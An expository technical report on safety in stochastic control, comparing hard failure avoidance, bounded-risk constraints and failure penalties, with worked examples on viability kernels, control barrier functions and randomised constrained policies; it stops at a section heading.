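# Bounded-risk constraints and hard failure avoidance in stochastic control, and what failure penalties can express

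## Two ways to require that a controlled system be safe

Stochastic control is the study of how to steer systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as a drone in gusty wind or a chemical plant with fluctuating inflows. The designer of a controller usually wants the system to perform well by some numerical measure, such as yield or speed, and to avoid failure, meaning a collision, an explosion or some other event that the designer wants to rule out.

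There are two common ways to require that a controlled system be safe. Hard failure avoidance requires that the system never fail. A bounded-risk constraint is weaker and requires only that the probability of failure stay at or below a stated number, such as one in twenty. Many engineers instead subtract a fixed failure penalty from the system's score whenever it fails, then look for the controller with the best average score. Whether this approach meets either requirement is a mathematical question, and stating it precisely takes some formal definitions.

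### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a controlled random system is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. At each time step, the system is in some state s and the controller picks an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the controller receives a numerical reward r. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

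One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go back to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

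A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, possibly at random or using the past. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a more literal reading of γ, in which each step carries an independent chance of 1 − γ that the run moves permanently to a "death" state with no further reward. Since the system is random, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. G(π) denotes the expected return, the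 average over all the runs that policy π could produce from a given start.

The value function V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r + γV(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In words, the value of a state is what the best action earns now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Dynamic programming is the method of solving this recursion, and for a task with a fixed number of decisions it works backwards from the last one.

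The can-collecting robot shows how one step goes. Suppose (these numbers are an illustration) that a search brings in 3 cans, waiting brings in 1, a search on a low battery drains it with probability 0.4, and γ = 0.9. With one decision left and a high battery, searching is best and earns 3. With one decision left and a low battery, searching is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6, recharging is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1, so the robot should wait. Now step back to two decisions left, again on a low battery:

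- Searching is worth 0.6 × (3 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.4 × (−3 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.22, because the rescuers leave the battery fully charged.
- Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.
- Recharging is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Recharging is now the best choice, although it was pointless as a last action. The calculation needed only the values one step ahead, not a list of whole plans, so the method stays manageable over long tasks. It works because the objective splits into a part earned now and a part earned later.

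### Failure and risk

The failure set F contains the states that the system should never enter. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) treats F as absorbing, which means that once the system reaches F it moves to a sink state and stays there, so a run can fail at most once. From here on, this report makes the same modelling choice, but failure does not have to be final. The can-collecting robot goes back to work after a rescue and can run out of battery again. Sutton and Barto point out that the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart can be set up either way, as separate attempts that each end with a fall or as one endless task with a reset after every fall.

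A controller that only checks at each step that it is still outside F can enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. When there is no noise, the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever are called the viability kernel, a smaller set than the states outside F.

The risk ρ(π) is the probability that a run under policy π, from a given start, ever enters F. With it the two requirements become two optimisation problems:

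- Hard failure avoidance: maximise G(π) subject to ρ(π) = 0.
- Bounded risk: maximise G(π) subject to ρ(π) ≤ η, for some η greater than zero.

The two requirements are written the same way except for the number on the right-hand side, but they constrain individual runs quite differently. A single failure is enough to show that the controller broke the first requirement, but not the second with η = 0.05, because that bound applies to the whole distribution of runs the controller might have produced.

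Designers accept the weaker requirement mostly because noise can make the stronger one impossible to meet. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, start from the premise that designers of stochastic systems can guarantee safety only up to some probability. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an article on searching simulations for likely failures, designers of self-driving cars, for example, cannot eliminate failures completely in such a complex and random environment. Sometimes people also already state the specification as a bound. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many safety requirements in robotics naturally take this form, such as a cap on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode.

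An older example comes from chemical engineering. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, controlled a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the outflow stays near a specified rate, but the inflows are random, and the tank's level and concentrations have to stay within limits. A controller designed only to stay within the limits would let the outflow vary too much. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore sought the best performance that keeps the risk of leaving the limits below a threshold the user picks, rather than the lowest possible risk. Bounded-risk constraints generally work this way. They treat any risk up to η as acceptable and don't favor a controller whose risk is far below η.

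### The failure penalty

The shortcut is to leave the constraint out and change the reward. The designer picks a number p and subtracts it from the reward whenever the system fails. To see what this does to the objective, imagine a counter that records 1 at the moment of failure and 0 at every other step. Because a run fails at most once, the counter's total is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not, and its average over runs is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki use this device to write risk as an expected return in its own right. Subtracting p at each failure therefore turns the objective into

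G(π) − p · ρ(π)

This is the penalised objective, and a policy that maximises it is a penalised-optimal policy. The penalty p is the most expected return that the controller should give up to remove one unit of risk. At p = 40, for example, it should give up to 0.4 of expected return to cut the risk by one percentage point.

If the return discounts later rewards, however, it also discounts the penalty, so a failure at step k lowers the return by only γᵏp. The ρ in the formula is then the discounted risk, which gives later failures less weight. This is harmless for hard avoidance, because the discounted risk is zero exactly when the ordinary risk is zero. It can matter a good deal for a bound, because a policy that is certain to fail at step 20 has a discounted risk of only about 0.12 when γ = 0.9.

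The penalised objective is appealing because it is still a sum of rewards, so the Bellman equation and standard software still apply. Geibel and Wysotzki show that, when return and risk have the same discount factor, a weighted combination of the two has the same optimal deterministic policies (those that pick one action in each state) as adding a fixed negative reward on entry to a failure state. Ordinary methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, can then optimise this objective without a model of the system. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly attributes the popularity of constraints on expected cumulative safety cost to that cost having the same structure as the value function for reward.

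A bound on the risk of a whole run is harder to handle. Dynamic programming can find the policy with the highest return, and Schmid and colleagues give a similar recursion that finds the policy with the highest probability of staying safe. But a designer may want the highest return at a given level of safety. Whether the controller may then take a 2 per cent chance of failure in its current state depends on how much risk it would have run if the noise had sent it to a different state, and the current state does not record that. Schmid and colleagues conclude that standard dynamic programming does not apply to this problem as it stands.

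The penalty is convenient and has a decent track record. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on a suite of simulated safety tasks in which penalty methods found useful controllers that met the constraints, and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. They add that practitioners still choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb, without knowing when it ensures safety or how it affects performance on the original task.

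Geibel and Wysotzki were more doubtful. They call a large negative reward a "seemingly straightforward" fix, but object that the designer does not know how much risk the resulting controller will run. They also object on moral grounds. If the return measures the yield of a chemical plant, it seems wrong to them to include an explosion that could kill people in the same measure. Mathematics can settle only the first objection, which also bears on Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis that any goal can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. "Earn as much as possible, but fail no more than one time in twenty" sounds like a goal, but it is less clear what reward signal would express it.

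### Four routes for a delivery robot

In an example with made-up numbers, a delivery robot at its depot has to pick one of four routes. It makes a single decision and there is no discounting, so ρ is the probability of failure. Each route's expected reward is the average over all runs on that route, before any penalty. The risk bound is η = 0.05.

| Route | Expected reward G | Probability of failure ρ | Meets ρ = 0 | Meets ρ ≤ 0.05 |
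|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Careful | 2 | 0.01 | no | yes |
| Middle | 5 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 | no | no |

Under hard avoidance the robot must take the sheltered route, the only one with zero risk, and it earns 1. Under the bound it may take any of the first three routes. The best of these is the middle one, which earns 5 and has exactly the maximum risk allowed. This assumes that the robot commits to one route, and the answer changes if it may choose its route at random. The careful route is safer than the bound requires, but it earns 3 less than the middle route.

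An engineer who uses a penalty picks p without writing down either of the last two columns, and the robot takes whichever route has the highest G − pρ. For the penalty to stand in for a requirement, there must be some fixed p for which every policy that is optimal under the penalty meets the requirement and earns as much as the best policy that meets it. This must hold for every optimal policy because a learning algorithm returns just one of them, and the designer can't choose which. A penalty can fall short by allowing too much risk, or by making the controller so cautious that it gives up reward the requirement would have allowed. Massiani and colleagues pose the problem this way for hard avoidance (ρ = 0), and one can ask the same about a bound (ρ ≤ η).

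## Staying inside a viable set, and what noise does to it

Hard failure avoidance is easier to analyse than a bounded-risk constraint, because a designer can work out in advance which states and actions it rules out. It rules out the failure set and also any state outside that set from which failure is unavoidable.

In a toy version of the car approaching a wall, the state is the distance to the wall, in cells, and the speed, from 0 to 3. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if it has to move further than the distance left. At speed 3 with two cells left, the driver can pass the one-step check by braking to speed 2 and moving two cells. But a crash is already unavoidable, because the car is then touching the wall at speed 2, and even full braking leaves it at speed 1 with no cells left.

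### Computing the viability kernel

If a system without noise ever leaves the viability kernel, it fails within finite time whatever the controller does. To compute the kernel, start with K₀, the set of all states outside the failure set, and repeatedly delete every state with no action leading back into what remains:

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : f(x, u) is in Kₙ for some action u }

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x under action u. The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing.

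For the car, the first round deletes speed 2 with no cells left and speed 3 with zero or one cell left, because even full braking leads immediately to a crash. The second round deletes speed 3 with two cells left, because the only move that avoids an immediate crash leads to a state deleted in the first round. The third round deletes nothing, so the kernel requires at least one cell left at speed 2 and at least three at speed 3.

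Kₙ consists of the states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least n more steps. Stopping the procedure early is therefore dangerous, because the resulting set is too large and includes states from which failure is eventually unavoidable.

The procedure must end if there are finitely many states, since every round but the last deletes at least one, but it may never end if the state is continuous. For example, if x′ = 2x + u, the safe set is [−1, 1] and the control u is at most 0.5 in size, the remaining interval's half-width starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. The interval approaches the true kernel [−0.5, 0.5] but never reaches it. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) reports the same difficulty for a system whose state is itself a probability distribution, and gives conditions under which the procedure finishes.

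### The invariance kernel

With noise, the next state is f(x, u, w), where w is a noise value that the controller learns only after it has acted. The deletion rule becomes stricter:

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : for some action u, f(x, u, w) is in Kₙ for every possible w }

The states that remain after all the rounds form the invariance kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever, whatever the noise. Some authors call it the discriminating kernel, and Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, call it the robust viability kernel. They point out that it becomes the ordinary viability kernel when the noise can take only one value.

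The rule depends only on which noise values are possible, not on how likely each one is. A gust of wind that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as one that occurs every other step. Zero risk requires this caution. Doyen and De Lara note that if the possible noise sequences can be listed and each has positive probability, then the states from which a controller can stay safe with probability 1 are exactly the robust kernel.

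### An ordinary problem with fewer actions

Risk is the average of the failure counter over runs, so it is zero only if the counter is zero on every run, apart from runs with a total probability of zero. Hard avoidance therefore restricts each trajectory individually. A trajectory satisfies it by staying in the kernel, which it does if every action keeps it there.

This makes the optimisation much simpler. The designer removes the states outside the kernel and, in each remaining state, the actions that could lead out of the kernel. This leaves an unconstrained Markov decision process, and the Bellman equation applies as usual, with the maximum taken over the remaining actions. In the car example, a driver at speed 3 with six cells left may brake or hold the speed. With five cells left the driver must brake, because holding the speed leads to speed 3 with two cells left. This rule depends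 only on the current state, not on how the car got there or what might have happened on another run.

Massiani and colleagues make this argument for systems without noise, and expect their results to hold for noisy systems when the invariance kernel replaces the viability kernel. They conclude that some optimal policy is deterministic and that the best policy does not depend on where the system is likely to start. Neither conclusion holds in general when the risk bound is above zero. The same structure makes it possible to enforce hard avoidance with a finite penalty.

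The reduction is hard to use in practice because designers rarely know the kernel accurately. It also requires a kernel to exist, and with noise there may not be one.

### How noise empties the kernel

Consider a system with one number as its state:

x′ = x + u + w

The safe set is [−1, 1], and the control u is at most 0.5 in size. Suppose first that the noise w is also at most 0.5 in size. From x = 1, the controller can choose u = −0.5, which moves the state to 0.5, and the noise then leaves it between 0 and 1. Every other state in the set also has a control that keeps it inside, so the first round deletes nothing and the invariance kernel is the whole interval.

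Now let the noise be as large as 0.6. Suppose that the interval [−c, c] remains after some round. To be sure of landing in it again, the controller has to bring x + u to within c − 0.6 of zero. It can move the state by 0.5, so it can do this from any x within c − 0.1 of zero. Each round therefore takes 0.1 off the half-width:

1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5

The last interval, [−0.5, 0.5], has length 1, but the noise can spread the next state over a range of length 1.2. No action can therefore guarantee that the next state will be in the interval, so the sixth round deletes everything. If a run starts at 0 and the noise is +0.6 every time, the state goes to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and then 1.1, even though the controller always steers back towards 0.

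| Noise | Invariance kernel | Safe steps the controller can guarantee from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | [−1, 1] | unlimited |
| At most 0.51 | empty | 50 |
| At most 0.6 | empty | 5 |
| Gaussian | empty | 0 |

In the second row, raising the largest noise value from 0.5 to 0.51 shrinks the kernel from the entire safe set to the empty set, although the controller can still guarantee 50 safe steps. Small model errors can therefore matter greatly over an infinite horizon. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) makes the general point that a bound on the error in one step does not extend to infinitely many steps. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, face this problem when they replace a continuous state with a grid. Their error bound grows with the horizon, so the grid works for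 a finite horizon but not an infinite one.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so whatever the controller does, the next noise value may be large enough to push the state out of [−1, 1]. The first round therefore deletes every state and leaves the kernel empty, however small the standard deviation.

The standard deviation does affect how soon failure comes. Suppose that it is 0.3. The best the controller can do is to bring x + u to exactly 0, and the system then fails if the noise is larger than 1 in size, which has probability of about 0.00086. No policy can get the failure probability of a step below this. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is therefore at most

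(1 − 0.00086)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

and the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is at most about 0.0002.

Cutting off the noise distribution at some largest value would make the kernel non-empty here only if that value were 0.5 or lower. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 exceeds 0.5 in size on about one step in ten, so the resulting guarantee would rest on an assumption that regularly fails. In other problems a cut-off is often reasonable, and an engineer might justify it by arguing that real noise is never truly Gaussian.

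Small, rare shocks can add up to a substantial chance of failure. Doyen and De Lara study a whole-number version of the system, in which the state must stay in {−1, 0, 1}, the controller has to add or subtract 1 at every step, and the noise is −1, 0 or 1. State 0 is the dangerous one, because the controller must step off it and a shock in the same direction then pushes the state out. The first round of deletion removes 0, and the second removes the other two states. With a 1 per cent chance of a shock in each direction at each step, they report a 67 per cent chance of surviving 40 steps from 0, but their recursion swaps two of the transition probabilities out of that state. With the dynamics as they define them, the chance is about 82 per cent.

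### Why survival forever has probability zero

The Gaussian calculation applies to any system whose probability of failure at each step is at least some fixed ε > 0, whatever the controller does. The chance of surviving n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Schmid and colleagues accordingly remark that, under mild assumptions on the dynamics, a stochastic system has probability zero of staying safe forever.

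Bounded noise can have the same effect. In the earlier example with noise of at most 0.6, if the noise is spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, most single steps carry no risk. But if the controller always steers towards 0, six noise values in a row that add up to more than 3.5 will cause a failure. Such a run has a probability of about one in two billion. Slower ways to fail also need a long series of nearly extreme values, so failure is extremely rare. Yet every block of six steps carries at least that one-in-two-billion chance, so the probability of surviving forever is still zero.

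Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a general version in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They consider a system with its controller already in place, continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and bounded noise that has a positive probability of falling near each of its possible values. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a non-empty set that the system never leaves once inside, whatever values the noise takes.

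One direction is obvious. The other is more surprising, since it turns any positive chance of survival, however small, into a certainty somewhere else. The idea is roughly this:

1. Suppose that the system has a positive chance of surviving forever from some state. Along the runs that do survive, the chance of surviving the rest of the run must climb towards 1.
2. The safe set therefore contains states whose chance of survival is as close to 1 as one likes. Since the set is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous, some state has a chance of exactly 1.
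3. From such a state, the system can only move to other states with a survival chance of 1, except with probability zero. These states therefore form a set that the system almost surely never leaves.
4. Because the noise can fall near any of its possible values, continuity strengthens "almost surely" to "whatever the noise does".

Gao and colleagues give a counterpart for systems whose controller has yet to be chosen. If a policy can keep the system in a set forever with at least some fixed positive probability from every state in it, then the set must contain a smaller, invariant set in which the controller can keep the system with certainty. Survival probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 occur only at states outside the invariant set, from which the system may or may not reach it before leaving the larger set.

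Wu and colleagues use this to split an infinite-horizon problem into two manageable ones. They first compute a robust invariant set, which requires knowing only the range of the noise. They then use noise samples to certify a lower bound on the probability of reaching that set within a finite time without failing first.

The assumption that the safe set is bounded matters here. A ship that must not run aground can sail away from the coast, so that its distance from the shore follows x′ = x + 1 + w, where w is Gaussian noise. Every step carries some risk, so the invariance kernel is empty. But the risk shrinks quickly as the ship gets further out, so the ship has a positive chance of never running aground. Most engineered systems can't escape this way because they have to keep operating near their limits.

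When the invariance kernel is empty, systems like these cannot achieve zero risk over an infinite horizon. Massiani and colleagues write that their definition of safety does not suit such a system, and that the designer should consider a bounded-risk constraint instead because they expect penalties to harm performance.

### Control barrier functions and a mistaken guarantee

In continuous time, engineers often enforce hard avoidance with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its edge. Without noise, it is enough for the controller to choose actions that satisfy

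dh/dt ≥ −h

The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, so h stays above h(0)e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero. An engineer can add such a condition to any existing controller as a safety filter. Massiani and colleagues caution that a valid h is hard to find and that the chosen set is usually a conservative part of the viability kernel.

The natural way to allow for noise is to replace dh/dt with the expected rate of change of h. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), by Andrew Clark, claimed that this condition keeps the system safe with probability 1 when the controller can observe the true state. That would have been remarkable, because it would have guaranteed safety under Gaussian noise without unlimited control. Several later papers relied on the claim.

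*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a very simple example to show that the claim is false. Clark is an author of both the original claim and the correction. Let x be a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, with no control. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. But the condition limits only the average change in h, not its fluctuations, and a Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative with probability one half at any later time.

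The proof has a subtle error. Clark divided time into intervals between the moments when h crosses a fixed level, and showed by induction that the desired inequality holds on each interval. These intervals cover all of time only if the crossing moments go to infinity. But once a Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it again infinitely often within any period after that, however short. All the crossing moments therefore coincide, and the induction doesn't cover any time after the first crossing.

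So and colleagues could rescue a related guarantee. It uses a reciprocal barrier function, such as 1/h, which grows without limit at the edge of the safe set. The original proof for this version had the same gap, but a different argument shows that the result is correct if the system starts strictly inside the set. Translated back to h, the condition becomes

expected rate of change of h ≥ s²/h − h²α(h)

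where s is the size of the random fluctuations in h, and α is an increasing function that is zero at the edge. The term s²/h is new, and it blows up as h approaches zero unless the fluctuations die away there. The controller must therefore be able to push back with unlimited force. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already observed that control inputs need to be unbounded at the safety boundary.

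A push that grows without limit near the edge can still fail to keep the system inside the set if it grows too slowly. When s is constant and the push is proportional to h⁻ᵏ, So and colleagues show that the system reaches the edge with positive probability if k is less than 1, as with a push of 1/√h. The system never reaches the edge if k is greater than 1, and if k equals 1 the outcome depends on the strength of the push.

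Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give conditions for almost-sure safety and a weaker version that estimates the probability of staying in the safe set.

Real actuators have limits, and digital controllers act only at intervals. The second restriction alone makes it impossible to guarantee that a controller avoids failure under Gaussian noise. Even if the controller in the interval example could apply a control of any size and return the state to exactly 0 at every step, it would fail with probability 0.00086 each time, because the noise arrives after it has acted.

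## What a bound on failure probability requires

When noise leaves the invariance kernel empty, a designer who still wants a guarantee has to accept some risk η above zero. The designer also has to state what η covers, because a bound of 1 per cent allows very different amounts of danger depending on whether it applies to the whole mission, to each step, or to a total in which later failures count for less.

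### Missions, steps and discounting

A joint bound covers a whole mission of N steps:

P(xₖ is in F for some k ≤ N) ≤ η

This is the bounded-risk constraint on ρ, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint. A stage-wise bound applies to one step at a time:

P(xₖ is in F) ≤ η, for every k ≤ N

Suppose the system can recover from failure and meets a stage-wise bound of 1 per cent over 100 steps. If the same 1 per cent of runs are in F at every step, the mission risk is also 1 per cent. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If a different 1 per cent of runs enter F at each step, every run fails at some point and the mission risk is 100 per cent. The stage-wise bound permits all three cases. To keep the mission risk at 1 per cent with independent steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.01 per cent.

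Schmid and colleagues note that stage-wise bounds are especially popular for problems with no end date, where a joint bound usually can't be met. For a finite mission, they argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful.

Joint bounds are harder to compute with. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation is to bound the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the joint risk, because a run with seven unsafe steps counts seven times toward the expected number but only once toward the joint risk. A controller that keeps the expected number within a given bound therefore keeps the joint risk within it too.

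But the approximation can be too conservative. Schmid and colleagues describe a fishery that must keep its stock above a threshold for 100 steps with probability 0.75. They find policies that do this, but an earlier method by Ono and colleagues, which counts unsafe steps, would treat the problem as infeasible. Counting can also rank policies wrongly. In another of their examples, one policy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, while another has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe at the last step only. The expected counts are 0.3 and 0.2, so minimising the expected count selects the policy that fails twice as often. These problems do not arise if failure is final and is counted only once, because the expected count then equals the joint risk.

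A related approach bounds the average probability of being unsafe over the steps of the mission. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that this is necessary but not sufficient for a joint bound at the same level. Mestres and colleagues get a sufficient condition by dividing the bound by the number of steps. For a 100-step mission with a joint bound of 1 per cent, an average above 1 per cent violates the joint bound, an average of at most 0.01 per cent guarantees it, and an average in between may or may not satisfy it.

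Discounted risk can be read as the probability that the system fails before a random end time, if the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps, but a bound on discounted risk does not guarantee the same bound for a 100-step mission. A failure at step 100 is weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a discounted risk of 1 per cent allows a mission risk of up to 2.7 per cent.

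### The highest attainable probability of staying safe

Before looking for a good policy that meets a joint bound, a designer needs to know whether any policy does. A backward recursion gives the answer. Let Sₖ(x) be the highest probability with which any policy can keep the system safe from step k to the end of the mission, starting from state x. At the end, S_N(x) is 1 if x is safe and 0 if x is in F. For earlier steps,

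Sₖ(x) = max over u of E[ Sₖ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) ] if x is safe, and 0 if x is in F

where E is the average over the noise w. The recursion works because the probability of surviving the rest of the mission is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of surviving from there. Doyen and De Lara prove that it gives the true maximum when the noise is independent from step to step, and that a policy can achieve the maximum by always picking the best u.

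In their whole-number system with safe states −1, 0 and 1, only a step from 0 is dangerous. If a shock has a probability of 1 per cent in each direction, the controller is certain to survive the last step from −1 or 1, and survives it from 0 with probability 0.99. With two steps left, the system moves from 0 to −1 or 1 if there is no shock, and returns to 0 if a shock pushes it in the opposite direction. The probability of surviving both steps from 0 is therefore 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9899.

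| Steps left | From 0 | From −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.9899 | 0.9902 |
| 3 | 0.9803 | 0.9899 |

Doyen and De Lara define the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β as the set of states from which some policy stays safe with probability at least β. For a three-step mission, the last row shows that this kernel contains all three states at 98 per cent, only −1 and 1 at 98.5 per cent, and none at 99 per cent. No controller can meet η = 0.01 over three steps from any state, so a designer who needs that bound has to change the system or the mission.

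The recursion is needed only to check whether the bound is feasible. It ignores return, and the policy it produces is usually much more cautious than the bound requires.

### A flag for past failure

To maximize return under a joint bound, the controller must account for both return and failure. If failure is final, the state always shows whether the run has failed. But if a drone strays into restricted airspace and comes out again, its later position doesn't show that it was ever there. Whether the mission counts as a failure then depends on the past as well as the current state, which breaks the Markov property that dynamic programming requires.

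Schmid and colleagues repair this by adding a single binary flag to the state. It starts at 1 if the initial state is safe, and follows the rule

bₖ₊₁ = bₖ if xₖ₊₁ is safe, and 0 otherwise

Once the flag drops to 0 it stays there, so its average final value E[b_N] equals the probability of staying safe. The pair (xₖ, bₖ) contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and adding the flag at most doubles the number of states. The controller can also behave differently after a failure, which can make deliberate failure worthwhile.

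The flag makes dynamic programming work for any fixed penalty on failure, because the penalty depends only on the flag's final value. But it does not solve the bounded-risk problem, because the bound also depends on the risk in runs where the noise turned out differently, and the flag does not record that risk.

### The trade-off curve

It helps to set aside the details of the policies and look only at the two numbers that matter. Each policy π has a risk ρ(π) and an expected return G(π), so it is a point on a chart with risk along the bottom and return up the side. The attainable set is the collection of these points for all policies. The trade-off curve is its upper edge, the highest expected return at each level of risk:

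G*(η) = the largest G(π) among policies with ρ(π) ≤ η

With deterministic policies alone, the attainable set may be a scatter of separate points. A mixed policy fills the gaps. The controller draws one of several deterministic policies at the start and follows it throughout. If it draws policy i with probability qᵢ, then

ρ = Σ qᵢρᵢ and G = Σ qᵢGᵢ

because both risk and expected return are averages over runs. The point for a mixed policy is therefore a weighted average of the points for its ingredients. Conversely, any weighted average of those points is attainable, since the controller can use the weights as its drawing probabilities. The attainable set for mixed policies is thus the convex hull of the deterministic points, the shape that a rubber band would enclose if it were stretched around them. Schmid and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions. Policies that randomise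 at every step add nothing, because some mixed policy always matches their risk and return.

Any point on the trade-off curve can be reached by mixing at most two deterministic policies. Suppose a mixed policy's point is on the curve. Since the hull is convex, some straight line passes through that point with no attainable point above it. Every deterministic policy in the mixture must lie on this line, because one below it would pull the average below the line. Either one of these policies is already at the point, or there is one on each side of it and mixing those two reaches it exactly. Schmid and colleagues state the result for every attainable point, which is slightly too strong. If there are only three deterministic policies and their points form a triangle, reaching the centre of the triangle requires all three. The bounded-risk problem is unaffected because its solution is on the curve.

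The delivery robot shows how much a draw can be worth. Its routes have risks of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and expected rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 10. To reach a risk of exactly η by mixing a safer policy with risk ρ₁ and a riskier one with risk ρ₂, the controller should draw the riskier one with probability

q = (η − ρ₁) / (ρ₂ − ρ₁)

For the careful and fast routes with η = 0.05, this is 0.04/0.09 = 4/9. The expected reward is 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 2 = 50/9, or about 5.56.

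| Plan | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Middle route | 0.05 | 5 |
| Sheltered or fast, with probability 1/2 each | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| Careful with probability 5/9, fast with probability 4/9 | 0.05 | 5.56 |

The last plan is optimal. The trade-off curve runs in straight lines from the sheltered route to the careful route and from there to the fast route, then stays flat at 10. Each extra percentage point of risk adds 1 unit of reward on the first segment and about 0.89 on the second. Such diminishing returns are general, because the upper edge of a convex set never bends upwards. The middle route lies below the curve, so it is not the best choice under any bound if the robot may choose between routes at random. If the designer forbids random choices, the middle route is the best choice at η = 0.05, and the ban lowers the reward by 0.56.

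### Why the best policy is often random

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. Adding a constraint on an expected total removes this guarantee, as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) explains, citing Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. The reason is easiest to see if the problem is rewritten as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints.

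Let m(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action a in state s. The designer chooses these numbers, all at least zero, to

maximise Σ r(s, a) m(s, a)

subject to two conditions. The first is a balance for every state s′, which requires visits to s′ to come from somewhere:

Σₐ m(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s, a)

where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second is the risk bound:

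Σ c(s, a) m(s, a) ≤ η

where c(s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads straight to failure. The sum on the left is the discounted risk. For a joint bound over a fixed mission, the designer can add the time to the state and set γ = 1. The solution gives a policy directly, because the controller should take action a in state s with probability m(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

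Without the risk bound, the possible values of m form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. A linear function always has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The risk bound makes a flat cut through the solid, creating a new corner wherever the cut crosses an edge between two old ones. Each new corner is a blend of two deterministic policies. The optimum is usually at a new corner, unless the best unconstrained policy already meets the bound or the cut passes through an old corner.

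Each further constraint can add one more deterministic policy to the mixture. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) cites the classical limit of one more deterministic policy than there are constraints, and tightens it by counting only the constraints that bind and are not redundant. The controller can also randomise in a few states instead of choosing a policy at random at the start. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions, counted across all states, than a deterministic one. With a single risk bound, the controller therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

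### How the best action depends on the start

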